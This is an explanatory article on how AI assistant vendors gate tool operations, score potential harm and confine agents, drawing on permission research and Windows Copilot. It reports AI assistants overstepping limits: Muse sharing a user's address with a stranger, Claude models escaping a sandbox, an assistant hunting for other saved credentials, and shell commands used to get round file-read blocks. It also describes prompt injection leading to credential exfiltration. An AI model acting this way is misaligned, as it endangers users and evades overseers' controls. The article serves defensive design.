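# What AI assistants are allowed to do, and how vendors decide

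## What an assistant can do and who controls it

An AI assistant is a language model connected to software tools that let it act for a user. With a file-deletion tool, for example, the model can delete a folder instead of only explaining how to do it. As of late 2026, assistants can change settings, search files, send messages, sign in to accounts and spend money, and companies sell them to the general public as well as to programmers. Many writers call these systems agents.

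An operation is one thing an assistant does through a tool, such as changing a theme, reading a file or sending a message. A gate is the rule that software applies before an operation to decide whether to run it, ask the user first, or block it. Vendors choose the gate largely by how much harm the operation could do. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a university lecture, reduces any such system to two questions, what the assistant can touch and when it has to ask.

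### From request to operation

The model acts on the computer only through the software around it. It receives the user's message along with a description of each available tool, which gives the tool's name and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as the name of a theme-changing tool and the value "dark". The surrounding software reads the request, applies the gate, runs the tool and sends the result back. The model reads the result and then either requests another tool or writes its answer. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this as a loop that repeats as long as the model keeps requesting tools. One task can take hundreds of rounds.

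An assistant's request for an action is separate from the action itself. In the developer documentation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a tool call can have the status "completed" before anything has happened on the computer, because the status means only that the model has finished writing the request.

Some tools, such as web search, run on the vendor's servers, and the result usually goes back to the model before the application is notified. The application can decide whether to enable the tool, but it generally can't ask the user before each search.

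The software enforces permissions, so instructions to the model can't replace them. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its programming assistant, written instructions affect what the model attempts, but the program controls what may run. OpenAI similarly warns developers, "The model's request to act is not user permission."

These controls have a weakness: the software checks a request, which may not show what the request will actually do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding assistants misusing files. Most of these assistants have built-in tools for reading and writing, which the software can check file by file. They also have a shell, a text interface that can run any program on the machine. If the software blocks the built-in tool from reading a file, the model can print the same file with a shell command. This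 loophole appears in 77 of the reports. A single script can also contain dozens of operations, so a user who approves one tool call may have approved all of them.

### Settings, permissions and the five gates

A setting is a stored value that governs how a program behaves. The colour theme is a setting, and so is the rule that an assistant must ask before it deletes anything, so whether an assistant may change a setting depends on the setting. A permission grants access to something, such as a folder, an account or an application. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes permissions limited to a single task, service, transaction or period of time.

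Permission to use a mail account still leaves open what happens when the assistant wants to send a particular mail. That is the gate's job, and there are five:

- Run the operation. The user may never notice it.
- Run it, report it and offer an undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle, which holds an assistant's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It suits edits and deletions. It does nothing for a secret that has already leaked.
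- Ask the user, through an approval prompt that allows or denies the operation before it runs.
- Hand the step to the user. The assistant stops, the user does the step in person, and the assistant carries on afterwards. OpenAI wants this for the last step of a password change.
- Refuse.

Asking for confirmation and handing over a step look alike on the screen because both interrupt the user, but the assistant performs the step only in the first case. If it has misunderstood the target, it acts on that misunderstanding once the user says "yes".

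Most products also have standing rules that allow, ask about or block a kind of operation, so that people don't have to choose how to handle it each time. When rules conflict in Claude Code, one that blocks overrides one that asks, and one that asks overrides one that allows, even if the losing rule is more specific. An organisation can also add its own check before the rules. Anthropic lets this check deny a call outright, but the blocking and asking rules still apply to any call it approves.

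### Who sets the gate

The vendor is the first to control what an assistant can do, because it writes the software. The vendor's role can be split between two companies. OpenAI, for example, trains models that other firms build into their own products, and it tells those firms to enforce confirmation and consent in their applications. The request for approval that a user sees may therefore come from a company that had no part in training the model.

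In a workplace, an administrator can also restrict what an assistant does. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code setting can apply to one person, one project or a whole organisation, depending on where it is stored. An administrator can therefore disable the mode that skips approval prompts, and an employee cannot turn it back on.

Users can set their own rules within the limits set by the vendor and the administrator. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) explains why this matters. Suppose a vendor blocks the assistant, for every user, from sending passport details to any website except recognised airlines. That rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants a passport number sent anywhere. Only rules set by the users themselves can suit both. Michael and Roesner also note the danger of giving a user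 too much control. A customer service assistant deals with many people at once, and none of them should be able to set its limits alone.

The maker of the tool has less influence. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, lets the maker label a tool as read-only or destructive, and an application may skip the approval prompt for a tool labeled read-only. These labels are only hints, since a dishonest maker can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. The standard therefore requires applications to distrust labels unless they have reason to trust the maker. If a label is missing, the default assumption is that the tool may change or destroy things. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but products differ in how far they follow this.

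### Why an assistant may do harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names four reasons why an assistant might take a dangerous action.

The first is overreach, where the assistant interprets the request correctly but goes further than the user would approve. In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's assistant Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, it sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this, Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*. Overreach like this is hard to spot because each step helped to sell the keyboard and there was no hostile text for a filter to find.

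An assistant makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an operation will affect. Zhong and colleagues report that an assistant tried to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, a bare tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead.

The third reason is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a page, file or message. The model follows them because it cannot reliably distinguish them from the user's instructions. Researchers have demonstrated the attack using only the description of a calendar event, read by an assistant that could also run code on the user's machine.

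The fourth reason is that the model is pursuing a goal of its own. For example, an assistant asked to free up space on a laptop might also switch off the activity log so that there is no record of what it does next. Anthropic wrote in the auto mode article that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all admitted to agents that had "gone rogue", as Osmonbekov (2026) put it in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, but that phrase does not identify the reason. Claude models have escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine them, to finish a task. This counts as overreach if finishing the task was really the aim, but the escape would look the same from outside if the model had a goal of its own.

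The four reasons leave out the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds user misuse, which can be malicious or careless, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026) gives an example of malicious misuse, citing a 404 Media report in which hackers described taking over well-known Instagram accounts. They said that they asked Meta's support assistant to change the email address on someone else's account, and that it did.

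Some cases fit more than one category. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt's routine steps hid an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic classes this as prompt injection, but the user had supplied the instruction, so a gate that checks operations against the user's own words had no basis for blocking the transfer.

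In 130 of the 290 reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection, the model took an action that did not match the user's intent. Prompt injection played a part in 21. The collection may undercount prompt injection because it favours damage that people notice and complain about, and someone whose password leaks silently won't report it. It also excludes cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action, so it has little bearing on requests that people later regret.

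### Five requests

A user might ask an assistant to switch to dark mode, find their tax documents, reformat a drive, sign in with a saved password, or stop asking for approval. These five ordinary requests show where it is difficult to decide what an assistant should be allowed to do.

A user can undo a switch to dark mode in seconds, and it affects nobody else, but the assistant may have no tool that changes only the theme. OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes an assistant that works through windows, menus and the keyboard, as a person would. If an assistant can reach the theme menu that way, it may be a few clicks from the security settings. It may instead change the theme by editing a settings file. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an assistant corrupted such a file during an installation and then deleted it, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens. Should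 permission depend on the harmless result or on the power of the tool that produces it?

A vendor might allow the search for tax documents without further checks because it changes nothing on the disk. But a search can go wider than the task requires. Another assistant, asked to find a file in one project, searched the user's entire home folder. Tax papers contain income, bank details and identity numbers, often a spouse's as well, and if the model runs in the cloud, whatever it reads leaves the computer. The risk is greater if the assistant can also send messages, because an instruction planted in one of the files could make it send the contents to a stranger.

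Reformatting a drive erases what is on it, which is what the user has asked for here. People have good reasons to do this, such as preparing to sell a laptop. But the request may not make clear which drive the user means. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user told the assistant "cancel my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An assistant could make the same error with two external drives that have nearly the same label. Even if it picks the right drive, the user may have forgotten what is on it.

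Signing in changes very little by itself, but it gives the assistant access to everything the account can do, so it matters more at a bank than at a recipe site. OpenAI's guidance on logins is mixed. A user's initial request can be enough for the assistant to log in to a site, but typing a password into a form counts as transmitting sensitive data. It is also unclear whether an assistant may use any credentials it finds saved. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the assistant searched the computer for other saved credentials to try after a login failed.

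The last request touches no file or account, but it would change which later operations need approval, including ones that neither the user nor the assistant has thought of yet. The user surely has some say over how often a program interrupts, but "stop asking" may mean for this command, for this afternoon or for good. People also tend to say it when they are tired of prompts and no longer reading them. To change the permission rules in Claude Code, the user has to choose an option on the approval prompt or edit the settings; typing "stop asking" into the conversation does not change them. If the model could lift the rules whenever it read such a sentence, anyone who wrote a calendar event that it read could lift them too.

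## How designers score possible harm

Designers split the possible harm from an operation into parts and score each part. Some operations are easy to rank without a method, since reformatting a drive can clearly do more harm than changing a theme. Scoring helps with less obvious comparisons, such as between reading a tax return, which could expose someone's income, and buying the wrong train ticket, which loses money. Much of the thinking comes from mobile phones, where apps requested access to cameras, contacts and messages long before AI assistants did.

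### Five measures

An operation's threat level is how much harm it could do, weighted by how likely that harm is. It depends on five measures, and for each one there are pairs of operations that differ mainly in that measure.

Severity is how bad the outcome would be if the operation went wrong. If an assistant permanently deletes the only copy of a document, the severity is low for a one-line reminder and high for a finished thesis.

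Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens. An assistant told to delete "the old draft" will probably pick the right file if the folder holds one draft, but may well pick the wrong one if it holds six. A wrong choice does the same harm in both folders. Small chances also add up over a long task. If an assistant picks the wrong target once in 1,000 operations, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 300 operations is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

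Reversibility is how fully, how easily and for how long someone can undo an action's effects. Moving a file to the recycle bin and erasing it permanently both remove it from its folder, but only the file in the recycle bin can be restored.

Reach is how much an operation affects beyond the task: other files, other people, money or the physical world. An assistant might change the default font on one laptop or on every laptop in a company. An administrator can quickly reverse either change, and neither destroys anything, but the second annoys several hundred people who didn't request it.

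Data sensitivity is how much damage the information could do in the wrong hands. It overlaps with severity, since a leaked bank statement is a worse outcome than a leaked shopping list. It still needs its own score, because opening either file is the same disk operation, and a scheme that scored only what an operation changes would give both a zero.

The obvious way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. This works for money, where a 1% chance of losing $500 and a 10% chance of losing $50 both come to an expected loss of $5. It works less well for scores, because an 8 on a ten-point scale may not be twice as bad as a 4. Multiplying can also give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance, though most people would rather put up with the nuisance.

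### Five questions for a phone permission

One way round the arithmetic is to ask questions in a fixed order and stop at the first one that settles the matter. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How To Ask For Permission*, worked out such a procedure for phones. At the time Android listed 124 permissions in warnings at installation, while the iPhone asked about only two, and each platform used a single method for everything. Felt and her co-authors wanted a designer to choose the method separately for each permission, by asking:

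1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, the phone grants the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be merely annoying? If so, the phone again grants it automatically. Making the phone vibrate is an example.
3. Did the user start the action? If so, the phone uses a trusted interface element, meaning a button or menu that the phone's own software draws inside the app. Someone sending a text has to press "send" anyway, so that press can also grant the permission.
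4. Can the user alter the action? If so, a trusted interface element works here too. The user might pick two photo albums instead of sharing them all, or correct a calendar entry before the app adds it.
5. Does the action have to work later, without the user's immediate approval? If not, the phone shows a dialog with "allow" and "deny". If it does, the phone warns the user at installation. A security app that wipes the messages on a stolen phone can't wait for the owner to tap "allow".

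When an app changes the wallpaper, the user can put the old picture back, so the designer stops at the first question and the phone lets the app go ahead. The phone also records which app last changed the wallpaper and offers a button to revert. Without that record, a user who kept finding a strange picture on the screen would not know which app to remove.

Felt and colleagues applied the questions to 83 permissions they had collected from four phone and web platforms. The phone could grant 55% of them automatically and handle another 23% through trusted interface elements. Another 16% needed dialogs, and the remaining 6% needed warnings at installation. When they tried the 20 most popular free iPhone apps, they found that five would have shown the user one dialog each and the other fifteen none. The researchers made these assignments themselves and said that the scheme still needed proper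 testing with users, so the results show that a phone could manage with few interruptions but don't show that people would be safer.

The procedure rewards splitting a broad power into narrow ones, and this carries over quite well to assistants. Felt and her co-authors recommended replacing a single control for all settings with separate controls for Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and other settings, so that each could be treated differently. Similarly, when a user asks an assistant to turn on dark mode, a tool that can change only the theme can run freely, but one that can rewrite any settings file can't.

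The third question, whether the user started the action, works poorly for assistants. On a phone, a tap on "send" shows that the user started the action, but with an assistant, the user starts the task and the assistant chooses the steps. Matt Robb asked Muse to sell a keyboard, and in that sense he started everything that followed, including the message that gave a stranger Robb's address.

The method also has gaps. None of the five answers leads to a refusal, because the researchers did not want to disable any app's features, and the questions don't cover how likely harm is. The paper does say that automatic granting may be wrong for a permission that many developers would have a motive to abuse, but it leaves that judgment to the designer.

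### Which harms people mind most

The second question requires evidence about what people find annoying. In *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012) asked 3,115 smartphone users how upset they would be if an app did various things without permission. The survey covered 99 risks, tied to 54 things that a phone lets apps do.

Vibrating the phone ranked lowest, and premium-rate calls and texts, which cost the owner money, ranked near the top. Revealing the phone's location did not rank high. The researchers also talked to 41 users, who described the lowest-ranked risks as merely annoying but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest. *Analyzing End-Users’ Knowledge and Feelings*, a later review of such research, reports that people minded losing their contacts more than losing other data on the phone, and that a permanently disabled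 device is among users' main worries.

*Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices* (Lee, Egelman and colleagues, 2015) reused five risks from the two ends of that ranking, including an unwanted Bluetooth connection, an un-muted phone call and screenshots of other apps, but focused mainly on data sensitivity. The researchers described a fictional head-worn computer to 1,782 American internet users and asked how they would feel if an app on it learned a piece of information and shared it without asking. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "indifferent" to "very upset". The researchers could not assume that the steps between answers were equal, the same problem that stops a designer from multiplying scores, so they compared only the share who chose "very upset".

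The share of people who were very upset was 96% for bank account information, 90% for website usernames and passwords, 28% for music on the device, 24% for age and 15% for gender. The recipient mattered too, but less than the kind of data. On average, 42% were very upset if the data went only to the app's own server, compared with 70% for friends, 72% for the public and 75% for work contacts. A designer who wants one quick test for a file search should therefore look at what is in the files before asking who might see them.

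Such surveys measure how people feel about imagined events, not the damage those events would cause. Someone may not worry about a company's server receiving a document because a server seems impersonal, even though a thief could break into it.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who already work with assistants, then surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 61.7% said they would never give an assistant access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% of root access, which gives a program control of the whole machine. Only 23.4% said they would never allow deletion, though 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it than other things.

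More than twice as many survey respondents would always refuse access to sensitive data as would always refuse deletion. This makes more sense for programmers than it might for other people, because programmers tend to keep earlier versions of their files. One interviewee, who once saw an assistant ask to delete the C drive, relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, but neither can undo the leak of a password. People without backups might well answer differently. The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums, so its results don't show how such people would answer.

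In the same survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Most of them must also have said they would never allow access to sensitive data. The two answers are compatible only if "read-only" means reading source code and other harmless files. A vendor that let assistants read anything because of the 98.1% figure would misjudge its users.

Context also changed the answers. Of those asked, 82.2% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, 81.3% were more willing when the request had clear limits, and 67.3% were less willing when it did not fit the task. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should state whether and how the user can reverse an operation, so that users can tell a deletion with a backup from one without.

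### Android's levels

Android puts a ranking of this kind into practice on every phone that runs it. As Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, Google's guide for app makers, explains, each permission has a protection level:

- Normal permissions pose very little risk to privacy or to other apps. The phone grants them when the user installs the app.
- Dangerous permissions give access to private data, such as location and contacts, or affect the phone more substantially. The app has to ask while it is running, and the user can refuse.
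- Signature permissions go only to apps that carry the same digital certificate as the app or operating system that defined the permission.
- Special permissions cover particularly powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps. The user switches them on in a separate page of the phone's settings.

Android separates normal permissions from dangerous ones by how much harm they could do, but the signature level depends on who made the app. Collecting battery statistics sounds harmless, yet the Android Developers reference pages list it at a level for system and development software. Android refuses some permissions to ordinary apps outright. The developer guide from RuStore, a Russian app store, describes the permission behind a factory reset as "Not for use by third-party applications". Formatting removable storage has a separate permission.

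Android scores each permission separately, which is a weakness. Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*, a guide for people who test apps for security flaws, lists internet access at the normal level, which means the user never sees a request for it. An app that also has permission to read contacts can then send the whole address book to its maker. The user approved access to contacts, but nobody approved combining it with internet access. An assistant with tools for reading files and opening web pages raises the same problem.

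Grouping permissions can also hide differences between them. To reduce the number of dialogs, the phone may present related permissions together, such as Google's example of sending and receiving text messages. Receiving a text exposes information to the app, while sending one contacts another person and may cost money, so the two score differently on both data sensitivity and reach.

### Scoring what happens on the screen

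Phone permissions control what an app can access. An assistant that taps through menus like a person can already reach almost everything, so a designer needs to score each individual action. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025), in *From Interaction to Impact*, built a classification for this purpose at Apple and the University of Washington. They drafted it, then revised it in workshops with 12 specialists in AI and interface design. It has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones, which cover what the user wants, what changes on the screen, and how the action affects the user and other people.

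The paper's treatment of reversibility is its most useful part. The first draft had only three grades, which workshop participants found too simple. The final version separates five cases. Some actions can be undone in one step, such as turning on dark mode. Others take several steps, such as deleting an account, where the user may have to prove ownership to restore it. Some can be undone only for a limited time, such as sending a message in some apps, where the sender has two minutes to retract it. Some become harder to undo after a certain point, such as placing an order, which is easy to cancel before it ships but has to be returned by post afterwards. Others can be undone only if someone else agrees, such as deleting an account that only customer service can restore.

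A separate category covers the effects that remain after an action is reversed. Undoing a formatting change fully restores the document, but cancelling an order still leaves confirmation emails, and reverting a shared document leaves the edit in its history, where colleagues can read it. This matters for any gate that runs an operation and offers an undo button, because the button may restore the file but leave the operation's other effects in place.

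Three further categories concern problems that assistants are likely to meet. The first is repetition. An assistant that gets no reply may try again, which does no harm if it is pressing "save" but may if it is placing an order. The second is whether anyone can check the result. If a command to switch off a garden watering system fails, the owner may not find out until the water bill arrives. The third is time. One workshop participant accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app, did not notice, and studied at the wrong level from then on.

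Zhang and colleagues recorded 250 sequences of actions in real phone apps, and 16 trained raters scored the impact of 209 of them. An action had minimal impact if the rater would let an assistant do it without asking, moderate impact if the rater would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant impact if the rater would insist on doing it themselves. Permanently deleting an account was the typical example of significant impact. The raters scored 26.8% as minimal, 49.3% as moderate and 23.9% as significant. These shares don't represent everyday phone use, because the people who recorded the actions were looking for ones with consequences.

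Two raters scored each action independently. They agreed on the overall level 95.0% of the time but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Some extra disagreement is expected, because reversibility had five options and the overall level had three. Even so, trained raters with written definitions could not reliably judge how hard an action was to undo, and Felt's procedure starts with that judgment. A designer would do better to test reversibility by performing the action and trying to undo it than to rely on somebody's impression.

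The study also tested models from 2024. The best one matched the level humans assigned for 58% of the actions, though models have improved a great deal since then. In one error, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant when the history was already empty, apparently because clearing usually destroys something.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model that grades past sessions for harm on a single scale from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on scores 7. A score of 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

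These examples combine severity, reversibility and reach. A single score makes sessions easy to compare, which is why the company wanted the scale, but it loses information that a gate would need. Two operations might both score 7, one because it destroys records and the other because it exposes them, and a backup helps only with the first. The examples also come from software companies, so they give little guidance on scoring personal harm, such as a love letter sent to the wrong person.

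A second scale, also from 0 to 10, measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. Scoring this separately from harm is sensible because it distinguishes overreach from damage the user requested. If a user asks an assistant to reformat a specific drive, the action scores high on both scales. If the assistant reformats the drive on its own initiative to free up space, the harm is the same, but the action scores low on the second scale and counts as overreach. Neither scale includes likelihood because the model scored finished sessions, whose outcomes were already known, whereas a gate has to allow or block an action before it happens.

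### Labels on tools

Before an operation runs, the software often has little information beyond which tool the assistant is trying to use. It may also have a label from the tool's maker, such as "read-only" or "destructive" under the Model Context Protocol, but a dishonest maker can falsify the label.

Even an accurate label can mislead, because the maker applies it to the whole tool, while the harm depends on each use. The same upload tool can put code in a team's private store or make it public. "Read-only" also covers only one kind of harm. A tool that reads bank statements can be correctly labeled "read-only", but an application that skips the approval prompt because of that label ignores the sensitivity of the data. No one checks the labels centrally, and Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no authority verifies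 that a tool's name and description fully state what it does.

An application could have a model label tools instead of using the maker's labels. Yan tested this on 120 tools, chosen from a collection of 538 to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool by what it does (such as read, delete, send or spend), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment. A Claude model then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and expected inputs.

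The model identified the main action correctly for 90.0% of the tools. Keyword matching, which looks for words such as "delete" in the name or description, was correct for 78.3%. The gap was wider for the full set of labels, which the model got right for 72.5% of the tools and keyword matching for 43.3%. Yan had used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, and on the other 100 the model got the full set right for 69.0%.

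For a gate, it matters whether an error lets a forbidden action through or blocks a permitted one. Yan simulated a rule that blocked one category of action at a time. The model let through 14% of the tools in the blocked category because it failed to recognise them, and it wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. It could not help where the model was confident and wrong. The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and the action labels for five of them varied between runs.

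A rule against deletion is weak if it misses one deleting tool in seven, although these were deliberately hard cases and an ordinary set of tools should produce fewer errors. The test was lenient in another respect, because the human labels came from the same descriptions that the model read, and nobody ran the tools. A false description would have misled the people as well as the model, and the model's score would have counted as correct. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive, and concluded that the labelling was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

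### Eight requests scored

The table below applies the five measures to the five requests from the previous section and to three more. Each row gives scores for one plausible mishap, from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high). For reach, 1 means the mishap affects the user's other files or settings, 2 means it affects other people or money, and 3 means it affects many people or the physical world. The scores apply when no gate is in place, the drive has no backup, and the assistant has a tool that changes only the theme.

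*Author's illustration. The scores are judgements, not measurements.*

| Request | Mishap | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of undoing | Reach | Data sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to dark mode | Text is hard to read | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find tax documents | A stranger gets the contents | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Reformat an external drive | The assistant erases the wrong drive | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
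| Sign in to a shop with a saved password | The assistant orders something unwanted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stop asking for approval | A harmful operation runs unseen | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Email a contract to a client | It goes to the wrong client | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy a non-refundable $60 train ticket | The date is wrong | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mute notifications for an afternoon | The user misses a routine message | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

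Adding up the columns gives silly results. Reformatting the drive scores 8 and the train ticket scores 9, though most people would much rather lose $60 than everything on a drive. Multiplying severity by likelihood puts the drive (3) above the ticket (2), but it also gives muting notifications the same score as sending a contract to the wrong client (2).

The individual scores are more useful than any total because each one suggests a different precaution. The assistant might erase the wrong drive, so it should show the drive's name, size and contents before erasing anything. With the tax documents, the danger is where the contents go next, so blocking the assistant from sending messages while the files are open helps much more than having it ask permission to search. For the ticket, someone should check the date.

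A request that the assistant stop asking for permission has the worst scores in the table, because an operation that removes a check gets the same scores as the actions the check was blocking.

Likelihood is the column with the least evidence behind it. The surveys and classifications above offer evidence on severity, reversibility and data sensitivity, but almost none on how often an assistant picks the wrong drive. That likelihood would also change with the request and the circumstances. "Reformat the blue drive" is risky if there are two blue drives, and a search is riskier once the assistant has read a web page that a stranger wrote.

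### Muting notifications

In the table, muting notifications for an afternoon looks almost as harmless as turning on dark mode. One tap turns the sound back on, so a designer using Felt's procedure would stop at the first question, and the phone would let the assistant mute them.

Suppose that somebody tries to get into the user's bank account at two o'clock and the bank sends an alert, but the user doesn't see it until six because notifications are muted. The mute did not cause the theft, but it took away the user's chance to stop it, and turning notifications back on would not restore that chance. For this mishap, the row would show 3 for severity, 3 for difficulty of undoing and 2 for reach. Zhang's category for lasting or hard-to-notice effects would at least prompt a designer to consider this possibility, as the story of the language-learning app shows.

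On an ordinary afternoon, a bank alert is very unlikely to arrive while the phone is muted, and a prompt before every mute would be absurd. But the likelihood is low only if the mute and the theft are unrelated. An attacker could use prompt injection to have the assistant mute the phone and then reset the bank password, so that the alert arrives while the phone is silent. An estimate based on ordinary afternoons doesn't apply to such an attack.

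The best remedy is probably to split the operation, as Felt et al. proposed for phone settings. The assistant can mute chats and news freely, with a fixed end time and an undo button. Muting security alerts, including any from the assistant's own software, becomes a separate operation that needs the user's involvement. This works only if the phone can tell the two kinds of alerts apart. Some banks send their warnings as ordinary text messages, so a phone that mutes texts for the afternoon will mute those too.

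## What current products allow, ask about and refuse

Real products only partly follow the five measures. Since 2023, Microsoft has intermittently let assistants change Windows settings.

### Dark mode since 2023

In August 2023 Microsoft was testing Windows Copilot, an assistant in a panel at the side of the screen. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 22621.2129 and 22631.2129* (2023) listed sample actions including "Change to dark mode", "Turn on do not disturb" and "Take a screenshot".

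By December 2023, Copilot had 15 built-in operations, according to *AI In Windows* (2023), a short investigation by the security company Trail of Bits. It could switch the theme, set the volume, turn Bluetooth on or off, open an app or start a timed focus session. Some operations did less than their names suggested. For example, `set_wallpaper` only opened the settings page for backgrounds. Copilot asked the user to confirm each operation, and none of them could delete a file, send a message or spend money.

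Most of these operations would score close to zero on all five measures. Casting the screen to a wireless device would score higher, because it could show a private document to a whole meeting room, but it got the same confirmation as turning the volume down. Because the list was so short, treating every operation alike probably did users little harm. Trail of Bits was more worried about the future, when a longer list would increase the danger of an attacker using the assistant to act on a computer without anyone noticing.

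Microsoft (2024) expanded the list to include battery saver, the screen magnifier, live captions and "Empty recycle bin". It filed the last of these under "Device information", next to showing the computer's IP address. Emptying the bin removes the copies that make an ordinary deletion reversible, so it was closer to reformatting a drive than to anything else on the list. Microsoft wrote that Copilot would carry out a typed command and then confirm that it was done, but did not mention asking the user first.

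Microsoft then changed course and began turning Copilot into an ordinary app in June 2024, according to its *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 22635.3785 (Beta Channel)* (2024). In late 2025 the app gained limited help with settings. According to Thurrott's *Copilot on Windows 11 is Getting Settings Support in Preview*, a user who typed "Make my screen easier to read" got a link to the right settings page and made the change by hand.

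A separate assistant in the Settings app does more. It arrived in July 2025 on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. According to Microsoft's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025), the assistant offers to change a setting if it can and then offers to undo the change; otherwise, Windows shows the relevant settings and leaves the rest to the user.

The assistant in Windows Settings makes a change only after the user selects "Apply", according to Microsoft's *Exploring Windows Settings*. A small model on the computer matches the request to an existing setting, and if the match is uncertain, the user sees ordinary search results instead. Microsoft promises that users can easily undo a change, but Windows Central's *Windows 11 adds an AI agent to help you manage settings* reports that the undo option may appear if the user stays in the search box,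 and only for settings that support it.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced that Windows Search, the box on the taskbar, will directly carry out typed commands such as "switch to dark mode" and "enable airplane mode", according to T3's *Windows is getting its most significant upgrade in half a decade*. Over about three years, Microsoft has handled the same change of theme with a confirmation, a link and an "Apply" button, and Windows Search will soon make the change without any further step.

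Switching to dark mode was no more dangerous in 2023 than in 2026, so harm can't explain the differences. They probably depend partly on who chooses the operation. Someone who types "switch to dark mode" has named the exact change and left the model almost nothing to decide. Felt's question about whether the user started the action works well here, though it works poorly for long tasks.

The argument is weaker for another command planned for the same box. Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026) reported that users will be able to send a text message from the box without opening an app. The user starts that action too, but if the address book contains two people called Sam, the software has to pick one, and the wrong Sam may read the message before the sender can retract it.

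### How Windows confines an assistant

Copilot Actions can sort holiday photos, convert files or pull information out of a PDF. It looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, rather than working from a fixed list of operations. Microsoft began offering it to testers outside the European Economic Area in November 2025, and Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) warned them to watch it closely because it might make mistakes. A vendor can't write a rule for every possible click, so most of the protection comes from where the assistant runs.

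The feature is off until somebody turns it on in the Windows settings. When Microsoft announced it in October 2025, that choice was the user's. According to Microsoft's later support article, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator of the computer can turn the feature on, and it then becomes available to every account on the machine. If a parent turned it on for a family laptop, the children's accounts would have it too.

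Once the feature is on, the assistant gets its own account. Windows keeps a list, for each file and folder, of the accounts that may open or change it. An assistant that runs under the user's account can open whatever the user can, but if it has a separate account, Windows can keep it out of folders that the user can open. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares this to sharing files with family or coworkers who use the same device. The assistant's account is a standard one, without administrator rights, and the user can withdraw its access at any time.

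Running the assistant under a separate Windows account closes much of the shell loophole that Zhong and colleagues found. Windows checks the account whenever a program opens a file, so the same limits apply to shell commands and the assistant's built-in tools. The check doesn't protect folders the assistant is allowed to use, which can include Documents, Pictures and four other personal folders once the user agrees. The assistant can also open any folder that every account can open, and by default it can use any app installed for all users.

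The account also lets the activity log show whether the user or the assistant took an action, such as removing a document. The log serves the same purpose as the wallpaper record that Felt and her co-authors proposed, though it can't restore the document.

The third layer is the agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the assistant works while the user does something else. Windows also keeps each session's clipboard, keyboard and mouse separate. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), this separation makes it harder for an assistant to fake a window on the user's screen or type into the user's programs. The user can check on the work and take it over.

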